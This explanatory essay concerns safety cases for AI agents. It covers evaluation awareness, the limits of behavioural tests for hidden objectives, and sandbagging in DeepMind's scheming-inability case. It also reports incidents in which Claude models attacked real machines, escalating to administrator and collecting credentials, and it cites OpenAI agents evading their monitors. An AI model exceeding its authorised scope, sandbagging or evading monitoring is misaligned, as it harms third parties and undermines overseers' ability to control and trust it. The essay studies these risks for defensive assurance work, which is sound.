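Test results also put no upper limit on how often an agent fails in situations that the test left out. If one real invoice in 100 is of a kind missing from the test, such as a credit note in a foreign currency, the agent could get all 50 of these wrong each year. Anthropic's testing had a gap of this sort before its models attacked real companies. Anthropic says in its assessment of the incidents that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Those audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation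 with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope.

Anthropic has since built such a test. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates don't estimate how often the models would do so in real use, because the test uses an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear authorisation come up in practice. Anthropic also expects its tests still have other gaps.

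Agents also change. The vendor replaces the model every few months, and the company rewrites an instruction or connects a new tool. Strictly speaking, n goes back to zero each time. The company can argue that a small change leaves most of the old results valid, but the statistics don't support that judgement. It can also rerun all 500 invoices with little effort. But if it then keeps adjusting the instructions until the agent passes, the instructions will fit those 500 invoices, and a clean result will no longer be good evidence of how the agent handles others.

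Attackers pose a different problem because they choose the inputs. Suppose a certain wording fools the agent and would appear by chance in one invoice out of 100,000. A test on ordinary invoices would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it would use it every time. To assess this risk, testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would and report how much effort they put in. If they find none, the result applies only to attackers with similar skill and patience.

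### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make the test unrepresentative even if the tasks are well chosen, because the model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

Researchers can ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested, check its written reasoning for spontaneous remarks about testing, or look for signs in its internal activity that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six approaches on open models and found that their results were barely correlated. A claim that a model is "aware in 10% of tests" therefore means little without an account of how awareness was measured.

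A model's remarks about being tested are the easiest sign of suspicion to count. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some in a single exchange and others in a loop in which the model controlled a simulated robot. Where the reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the single exchanges and 6% of the loops. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others.

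If the model's suspicion that it was being tested caused the whole difference in unsafe rates, and the model voiced that suspicion in a fifth of episodes, the test would report an unsafe rate of 36% when the true rate was 39%, a modest error. But the suspicion may not have caused any of the difference, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the most blatantly dangerous. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation where the correct answer might be to refuse, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid anyway, and poured it. *SayDo* concludes that awareness of being tested had no systematic influence on outcomes.

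Counting a model's remarks about being tested also misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that writes type hints, a harmless kind of code annotation, when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers looked for cases in which it wrote the hints without mentioning a test in its reasoning.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which strengthening or weakening models' internal signal for "this is a test" changed how often they complied with harmful requests. According to *A Model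 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, adding or deleting such remarks in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions in one study, but had little or no effect on open models in another.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always bias results in the same direction. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they believed the situation was at least partly fake. They were right, so the test may have made them look worse than they are. But Mythos 5 had also dismissed the real internet as a simulation, and a model that makes this mistake can do real harm because it thinks it is in a test. Testers can't correct for awareness by adding to the failure rate, because nobody knows whether to raise or lower it.

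*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test prompts to resemble real use, varying their format, and running control versions. The accounts department can do better, because it can check the agent's real work in the payment queue before any money is sent. Someone could pick 300 of the year's proposals at random and compare each with the contract, the delivery note and the bank details on file. If all 300 were correct, the bound would be 1%. The agent couldn't have behaved specially for the test, because it was doing its ordinary job.

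### The case against behavioural evidence

Some claims about a model concern more than its error rate. Several laws and guidelines now ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, meaning aims that it would pursue in some circumstances but doesn't reveal. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't provide this:

1. A behavioural test records only what a model outputs.
2. A model that has a hidden objective but suppresses it during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one.
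3. No record of this kind can therefore establish that the objective is absent.

An assurance claim can be called "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence isn't of a kind that could support it. A fragile claim may still be true.

They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate stakes, such as limits on a specific capability, bias between groups, or resistance to a specified kind of disturbance. Tests can also establish that a capability is present, since one success is enough. So the accounts department can reasonably test whether its agent checks bank details on invoices like last year's, but it can't test in the same way whether the agent has an aim that would show only if it had more authority.

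Critics of the argument point to aircraft and medical devices, which regulators approve with the help of tests. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how those products fail and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products face, whereas neither is true of a general-purpose model.

The second step of the argument needs more scrutiny because it assumes that a model with a hidden objective never reveals it. Let s be the probability that such a model reveals its objective in one trial. If trials are independent, its chance of a clean record over n trials is (1 − s)^n. If s is zero, a clean record is just as likely with the objective as without it, and the argument holds exactly. If s is 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is about 5%. A tester who initially put the probability of a hidden objective at 10% should then lower it to about 0.6%.

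It is hard for a model to conceal an objective perfectly, because it has to recognise every test, including those that look like ordinary work, and stay consistent under questioning. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic's researchers paused its run to ask about real-world harm. It acknowledged possible harm in about 88% of answers soon after it had committed to uploading a malicious package, but in almost none later in the run. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so this isn't an example of a hidden objective, but it shows that testers who intervene can learn things they could not learn from a log of actions.

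Nobody knows s, and the trials may not be independent, because a model that recognises one test by some feature of the test software may recognise them all. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's safety report, thezvi describes Anthropic's view that a model hiding its capabilities would probably mention this in its reasoning at some point. He doubts that this will remain true, and expects it to fail just when the stakes are highest. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor, which gives his doubt some support.

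Developers draw on several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

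Seth and Sankarapu are right that a clean record can't verify that a model has no hidden objective. The record can still be evidence, but its weight depends on s, which behavioural tests of the same model can't measure. Testers could estimate s for models they deliberately trained to conceal something, but they would then have to assume that a model that learned concealment by itself would be no better at it.

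### DeepMind's case that a model can't scheme

A developer can avoid the question of whether a model has hidden objectives by arguing that the model couldn't act on them successfully. Google DeepMind made this argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a published safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Tests on substitute tasks indicate that Gemini lacks at least one.

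Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined both steps in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged that the test results gave "moderate" confirmation that the model lacked the stealth of top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak" confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

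Part of the gap is that DeepMind couldn't rule out sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A model that hides an ability gets the same test results as a model without it, so an argument that the model lacks the ability still depends on the model not deceiving its testers, which the argument was meant to avoid. The tests for situational awareness also covered a narrow range, and DeepMind hadn't specified what tools and memory the model would have once deployed.

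Barrett and colleagues also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both accidents involved privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks, but no concealment.

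The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital's loss falls below Barrett and colleagues' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses or a large number of casualties. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns a model that acts covertly. Still, a scheming model with access to a global update system might need to get only one change past its reviewers.

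Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the review, with little contact with DeepMind and no access to unpublished risk analysis. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind.

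### Evidence from inside the model

If outputs can't settle what a model would do, its internal activity might help. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model and how they produce its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu propose three kinds of evidence from it:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it works and predicts something about them, for instance whether an answer is deceptive.
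- Activation patching alters some of those numbers and checks whether the behaviour changes, which tests whether that part of the model really produces it.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during that training.

The best of the cited interpretability results are impressive. In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In another, the intention to refuse was detectable partway through a model's reasoning and then dropped sharply before the answer, which no one could have noticed from the output alone. In a contest to uncover a model's hidden objective, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. As described, the contest doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

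Researchers train a probe on labelled examples. They can produce deceptive answers about known facts for this purpose, but they have no examples of an objective that nobody has found. If the model represents that objective differently, the probe may miss it, and the negative result would mislead people in the same way as a clean test.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot of their approach, in which an independent verifier would rerun the developer's three pieces of evidence on secure hardware, against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the result even if the evidence failed. But the pilot would cover only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help with making biological weapons". The claim that prompted the proposal, that a model has no hidden objectives, doesn't seem to be of this kind.

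They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific, because a probe can give the same result every time without having found what drives the behaviour. They hope that agreement between three different methods would reduce this risk. The pilot is currently feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on the largest models inside secure hardware is not yet feasible. They would change their minds if ordinary behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if pilots found internal evidence no better than well-designed tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones.

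Anthropic's own investigation shows roughly what these methods can do in late 2026. Its researchers had full access to Mythos 5 and a strong reason to find out what it had believed. They used one tool that describes the model's internal activity in sentences and another that scores how closely that activity matches particular words. The results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic notes that the first tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and it puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience with them.

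Evidence about evaluation awareness has a similar weakness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes that seem to detect whether a model recognises a test may instead be reacting to the prompt's format.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it may widen as models grow. They consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as deception. They also list false confidence from a partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. The question hardly matters yet for a company that rents its model, because the company can't see inside it.

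### The incident that the first review missed

Records of past runs can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only if someone examines the right records. Anthropic's first review found three of the company's four incidents. It covered the 141,006 test runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an automated search by AI agents, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

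Staff came across the missing set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR for its independent investigation. It contained an attack from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how the model accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a duplicate network address. After the model tried and failed to abandon the task, it found a stranger's machine, used a password from a file there to become administrator, collected more credentials and viewed one person's personal information.

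The attack wasn't among the 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. Raftari concludes that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". He thinks an organisation that reports a clean review should be able to show that the transcripts are complete, nobody has altered the logs, the search would detect an incident, and someone independent has checked.

Anthropic's second, much wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

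Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but by the formula behind the rule of three, a search that does so could still miss up to 53% of such incidents. Even that figure assumes that the four are typical, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The reviewer can also be misled. When Anthropic tried out monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

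Independent reviewers depend on their access in the same way. For METR's review of the incidents, Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period in question and to let employees share confidential information. In an earlier, narrower assignment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and they say that none of their conclusions changed. Reviewers working on those terms can find a flaw in an argument, but they cannot tell whether a set of transcripts is missing.

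The accounts department can check the coverage of the agent's log by comparing two counts. If the payment system has received 5,012 proposals from the agent this year and the log contains 4,987, then 25 proposals have no record of how they came about. Someone should find out why before anyone draws conclusions from the rest of the log.

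## Joining containment and behavioural evidence in one safety argument

A company with a sandbox, a payment gateway and a clean test record still has to explain why these make its agent safe enough to use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power explain why their systems are safe enough in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI is still young.

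A safety case can accept some risk that things will go wrong. When Anthropic sketched some safety cases for AI in 2024, it wanted an argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages, but one for an accounts department can be much shorter.

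### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent rarely proposes paying a false invoice". Evidence is a fact or record that people can trust, such as the log of the 500 test invoices. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument might be that the test invoices resemble the ones suppliers will send next year.

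The argument is easy to leave out because a clean log looks just as convincing after suppliers start sending types of invoice the test didn't cover.

Engineers traditionally divide a claim about a whole aircraft into claims about parts whose behaviour they understand. Lee and colleagues explain why this works badly for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a vendor may update the model without the agreement of the company that uses it. Testers often have no reliable right answer to check against, so they compare the system with whatever it replaces. The accounts department could claim, for example, that the agent loses no more money than the staff did when they entered invoices by hand. The company can check this only if someone recorded the staff's mistakes.

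### "Cannot" and "will not"

The claim that an agent cannot cause a harm covers everything the agent might try, so a single success refutes it. Evidence for this claim comes from the agent's environment. The claim that an agent will not cause a harm is about what the agent tends to do when it could cause it. Training, tests and past conduct provide the evidence, which usually supports only the weaker claim that the agent will rarely cause the harm.

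The claim that a model cannot do something sometimes rests on its lack of skill, as in Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini couldn't scheme successfully. Such a claim may stop being true when a more skilled model replaces the old one. A payment ceiling, by contrast, holds for any model that can't get round the payment system.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research in November 2026 shows how much can depend on conduct. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

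- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

None of these is a claim that a model couldn't subvert its developers. The claims about training, tests and internal use also describe the past and present, so OpenAI needs a further argument to connect them to what its models will do next.

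### A safety case for the accounts agent

The accounts agent handles about 5,000 invoices a year, each for up to €5,000, from suppliers already on file. The company claims that the agent's harmful actions will cost less than €10,000 a year on average, and that bad payments can't exceed €100,000 on any one day. Both claims apply only to the current model, instructions and tools.

The gateway in front of the payment system now refuses any account that isn't on file and any second payment on the same order.

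| Harm | Claim | Rests on | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script reads the payroll or sends data out | Cannot | Sandbox | The container's settings, and a script that tries to get out and fails |
| A payment goes to an account that isn't on file | Cannot | Action policy | The gateway's rule, tested with false accounts |
| The company pays an order twice | Cannot | Action policy | The gateway's rule, tested with old order numbers |
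| Bad payments exceed €100,000 in a day | Cannot | Action policy | Limits that the payment system itself enforces |
| An email concedes money the company doesn't owe | Rarely will | Behaviour only | A random sample of the agent's real emails |
| A supplier doesn't get money it is owed | Rarely will | Behaviour only | Unpaid invoices compared with delivery notes |

Each claim that the agent cannot do something holds only while the conditions of the sandbox guarantee hold, and the gateway's rules depend on similar conditions. If a colleague gives the agent a route to the payment system that bypasses the gateway, the claims about accounts on file and repeated orders both fail.

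The safety argument relies on behavioural evidence for the last two harms because the company has no rule for detecting a costly concession in an email, and blocking an agent's actions can't make it pay a bill. The clerk is an additional safeguard for payments, but he doesn't read the emails.

### Multiplying the layers

The claim about €10,000 needs an estimate. For each kind of harm, let a be the number of attempts a year, meaning how often the agent starts the harmful action for whatever reason. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the chance that each layer misses an attempt, and let c be the average loss from one that gets through. If the layers fail independently, the expected harm is

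H = Σ (a × m₁ × m₂ × … × c)

with the sum running over the kinds of harm. The inputs below are invented:

| Harm | Attempts a year | Chance that the layers miss | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script reads or leaks the payroll | 2 | 0.01% (container) | €500,000 | €100 |
| Payment to a thief's account | 5 | 1% (gateway) × 10% (clerk) | €4,000 | €20 |
| Second payment on an order | 10 | 2% (gateway) × 50% (clerk) | €2,000 | €200 |
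| Email concedes money | 5 | 100% (no layer) | €1,500 | €7,500 |
| Supplier not paid on time | 20 | 100% (no layer) | €100 | €2,000 |

The total is €9,820, just under the claimed limit, and about 97% of it comes from the two harms for which the argument relies only on the agent's behaviour. With these numbers, a perfect container would save €100 a year.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails a year and the company checks 300 of them without finding a mistake. That result is still consistent with about ten costly emails a year, which would cost €15,000 and make the claim false. The figure for the container is a guess too, but it would change the conclusion only if it were several times too low.

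The multiplication also fails if one cause defeats several layers at once. The gateway compares each proposed account with the one in the supplier database, and the clerk's screen takes the account on file from the same database. Suppose that once in ten years, a forged letter persuades a colleague to enter a thief's account number there, and three invoices go through before the real supplier complains. That makes 0.3 bad proposals a year, or 6% of the five in the table. If s is the share of attempts in which the shared cause is present, the chance that both layers miss is

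s + (1 − s) × m₁ × m₂ = 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 6.1%

The table had 0.1%. The expected loss from thieves' accounts rises from €20 to about €1,220 a year, and the total to about €11,000, so the company's claim is false. Tests of the gateway and the clerk wouldn't reveal this if the database was correct at the time. Training the agent to resist injections wouldn't help either, because the agent looks up the account in the same database and would propose the payment even if it resisted every injection.

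Another check using the same database would add almost nothing. Phoning the supplier about every change of account, using the number in the signed contract, relies on different information. If these calls exposed nine in ten forged letters, the total would fall back below €10,000.

Shared causes can also come from the agent itself. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the systems monitoring them.

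### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a gap in how website-name lookups were handled. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* during that pause, on 28 September. OpenAI wants developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

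The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that combine containment with evidence about behaviour. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. They should also have versions of the model from the current run attack the sandbox, including every service the model could access. A live monitor should alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

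OpenAI also sets out who has to agree. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, along with written dissents that imagine how the run might go wrong. He thinks full adoption would be a great improvement but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. His doubt is reasonable, because a list of good practices provides evidence but no argument that the practices are enough.

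He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The formula for expected harm gives a practical reason to agree. A developer that records only successful escapes can't estimate the attempt rate, so it can't tell whether its models are well behaved or its sandbox is strong.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identified two obstacles: nobody knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and developers and regulators lacked the capacity to review safety cases. OpenAI's caution two years later suggests that at least the first obstacle remains.

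By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment. Once a model has wider access, alignment and controls on the whole system matter more. This is sensible, but it means the company needs its strongest evidence about behaviour as containment weakens.

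### Keeping the case current

Raftari proposes a cycle of five stages for testing powerful agents after the incidents of 2026:

1. Anticipate what could go wrong, including configuration errors and deliberate escapes.
2. Turn the limits into enforced rules, and give the agent a safe way to abandon an impossible task.
3. Verify the limits before the run, with a separate agent looking for ways round them.
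4. Monitor the run, and stop it when it crosses thresholds set in advance.
5. After an incident, find the cause and restart only once the correction has survived an attack.

Each stage must produce the evidence needed to authorise the next. Raftari offers the cycle as a set of hypotheses and reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether the cycle works better than ordinary security at the same cost.

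One of his tests compares the fastest possible harm with the time needed to raise an alarm and stop the agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has since built a control that stops research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. But an agent working at the pace of the attack on Hugging Face could take well over 100 actions during the hour allowed for the alert and the check. In the accounts department, staff have until the afternoon to stop a payment but no time to stop an email.

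Raftari also suggests scoring each layer from 0 to 1 and taking either the lowest score or the product of all the scores as the overall assurance. With six layers at 0.95 each, the lowest score is 0.95 and the product is about 0.74. Both methods suit safeguards that all have to work, but they would undervalue a backup such as the phone call to the supplier, because adding a layer can never raise the score. Raftari does warn that layers offer little extra protection if they depend on the same service or credential.

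*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that currently supports it. The operator sets a ceiling on that authority. Software selects the evidence that is valid and applies to the present situation, determines which claims it supports, and uses a policy to turn those claims into permissions and limits. The agent's authority shrinks if evidence stops applying and can grow again, up to the ceiling, when new evidence arrives.

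The main example is a trading agent tested in calm markets. A severe disruption makes those tests inapplicable even though the agent hasn't changed, so the system might cut the agent's position limits or require human approval. Orders already in a queue need a separate check, so each order carries the version number of the authority it was approved under. If an order is approved under version 41 and the agent's limit falls before the order is sent, the current version becomes 42 and the gateway rejects the order because the numbers don't match.

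Suppose the accounts agent's vendor replaces the model. The old test results for the payment ceiling still apply, because the payment system enforces the ceiling whatever the model, but the sample of the old model's emails no longer applies. Until the company has checked enough of the new model's emails, it could let the agent keep proposing payments but have a person approve every email. It would also repeat the attacks on the container, since a more capable model might find a flaw that the old one missed.

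This works only if the company learns about the new model. If the vendor changes it without notice, the software keeps granting authority based on outdated evidence. Somebody also has to record correctly which claims depend on which facts. The paper acknowledges that writing down a requirement adds no protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. The evaluation covered one simulated trading system.

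### What the safeguards cost

Tighter limits make an agent less useful or more expensive. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and Help Net Security puts the extra computing for OpenAI's monitoring at an estimated 20% of the model use it covers. An office can often estimate the cost of a limit before imposing it. If every email that mentions an amount has to follow a template, perhaps 300 a year won't fit, and a colleague will spend ten minutes on each. That is 50 hours, or €2,000 at €40 an hour. If the templates prevent four of the five costly emails, they save €6,000.

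Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. The virtual machine that confined Anthropic's Cowork agent also hid it from customers' security software, which monitors the programs and files on a computer but can't easily inspect those inside a virtual machine. In the formula, the stronger sandbox lowers one miss rate but raises another. Running the security software inside the virtual machine would let it monitor the agent, but may also give the agent access to it.

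One solution is to log whatever crosses the boundary and keep the logs where the agent can't change them. Raftari recommends separate infrastructure for logs, and OpenAI's guidelines suggest write-once storage. For the accounts agent, the gateway and the mail server can log every payment proposal and email. The company still won't see what each script does inside its container, but a script with one invoice and no network access can do little there.

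A boundary that people trust may also lead them to give the agent more freedom inside it. Claude Code's sandbox removed most permission prompts, so many more commands now run without anyone reading them first. This is reasonable for the harms the boundary prevents. But suppose that, after a year without a container failure, the accounts department lets the agent send three times as many emails. The expected loss from costly concessions then rises from €7,500 to €22,500, although the sandbox is as strong as before. The container's record is no evidence about the emails, so the company should check more of them before it lets the agent send more.

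## Whether new markets will close the gap

Nearly all of the expected loss in the accounts agent's safety case comes from emails in which the agent concedes money and from suppliers not getting what the company owes them. The gateway has no rule against either. A company of two hundred people can't research the problem itself, but it can buy hosted sandboxes, agent gateways, monitoring tools, certificates, audits and insurance. Each seller vouches for something different, often less than the product's name suggests.

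### What each seller stands behind

A company that hosts sandboxes can offer a warranty on the isolation technology, such as a microVM, and on the settings it controls. The customer still decides which files to put in the sandbox and which network destinations to allow. The host can also get its own settings wrong. Irregular's clients expected simulated networks with no outside access but got machines with a live internet connection. A warranty on the isolation technology alone wouldn't have helped them, because the fault was in the configuration.

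An agent gateway sits between agents and a company's systems and checks each request before it takes effect. FIOR, a British firm founded in 2025, sells one that gives every agent a certificate tied to the hardware it runs on. The certificate contains limits on scope, rate, time and network. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that the security firm NCC Group assessed 72 claims about the product in November 2026, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NCC Group found no unmet claims and had one doubt, about whether people with disabilities could securely install and use the gateway.

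The result is good but limited in scope. The assessors graded evidence that FIOR supplied about how it develops, ships and maintains the software, and how well the product protects itself. They didn't test whether every advertised function works or whether the gateway stops a misbehaving agent. The assessment isn't a certification, and it applies only to version 26.2. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but the assessors documented outgoing connections to a server that FIOR hosts, and didn't specify what those connections carry. The accounts department could take the assessment as evidence that the gateway is hard to tamper with, but it would still have to find out for itself whether the gateway's rules fit its invoices.

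Guardrail and monitoring tools flag or block suspicious behaviour. The most useful claim a seller can vouch for is an error rate, as Anthropic did when it published that Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in a small sample. A buyer can use that figure to estimate expected harm, which isn't possible with a list of features. Cunningham (2026), an executive at the monitoring vendor Darktrace, correctly points out that organisations are already using agents while official advice is still provisional, though this is also a sales argument. A monitor can only raise an alarm, and someone has to act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported a network scan by the company's agents, and staff let the run continue.

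The best-known certificate for agents is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has more than 50 controls, including some for prompt injection and unauthorised actions. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios and repeats the technical tests every quarter. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs, whose product runs over three million voice agents, went through more than 5,000 simulations. If the product had passed 5,000 independent simulations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%, by the rule of three. At that rate, if each of the three million agents faced one such attack a day, there could be up to 1,800 failures daily.

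The certificate also covers less than a buyer might assume. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an agent that reads invoices and then sell a version that also proposes payments. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results. Vendors can meet some controls on safety and social impact with documents alone.

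Auditors who work under AIUC-1 examine production code, settings and logs, while AIUC runs the technical tests. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) qualified as an auditor after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service platform. An auditor vouches for its examination of the evidence, for the system and period the audit covers. In October 2026, the accountants' association AICPA joined AIUC in a new assurance certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe their certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. CREST, a non-profit body, accredits testers, and Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* describes CREST's new standard for firms that test AI systems. The standard should help a buyer find a competent tester, who may still find that an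 agent is unsafe.

An insurer promises to pay after a defined event but doesn't claim that the agent is safe. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized US businesses a policy that covers an "AI Incident". Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that count, including an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output. The policy may cover money lost through manipulation, usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop, and some claims by third parties. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, adds that the policy will be "non-admitted", which generally means that state regulators haven't approved its wording or price and that no state fund will pay claims if the insurer fails.

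If the accounts company were American, such a policy might reimburse a payment that hidden text had diverted to a thief. Coverage is less clear for an email that concedes €1,500. The email may count as an AI Incident because it is an inaccurate output, but the benefit listed for those is the cost of correcting them and notifying the recipients, and the supplier may refuse to give up the concession. A payment that is late because the agent did nothing is even less likely to be covered. Much depends on the final wording, but the policy seems better suited to the harms that the gateway already prevents than to the two that make up 97% of the expected loss.

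### Rules that send buyers to these sellers

Official guidance already names some controls that organisations could buy. The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after the incidents of that summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC tells organisations always to run agents in a robust sandbox, to make an agent's traffic identifiable to outsiders, and to be able to halt the agent immediately. It also wants each agent to have its own identity, short-lived credentials, no network access by default, and logs that nobody can alter. Joint guidance from the NCSC and its foreign counterparts in May had gone further, calling for a central point that decides on every agent action, which is what FIOR sells.

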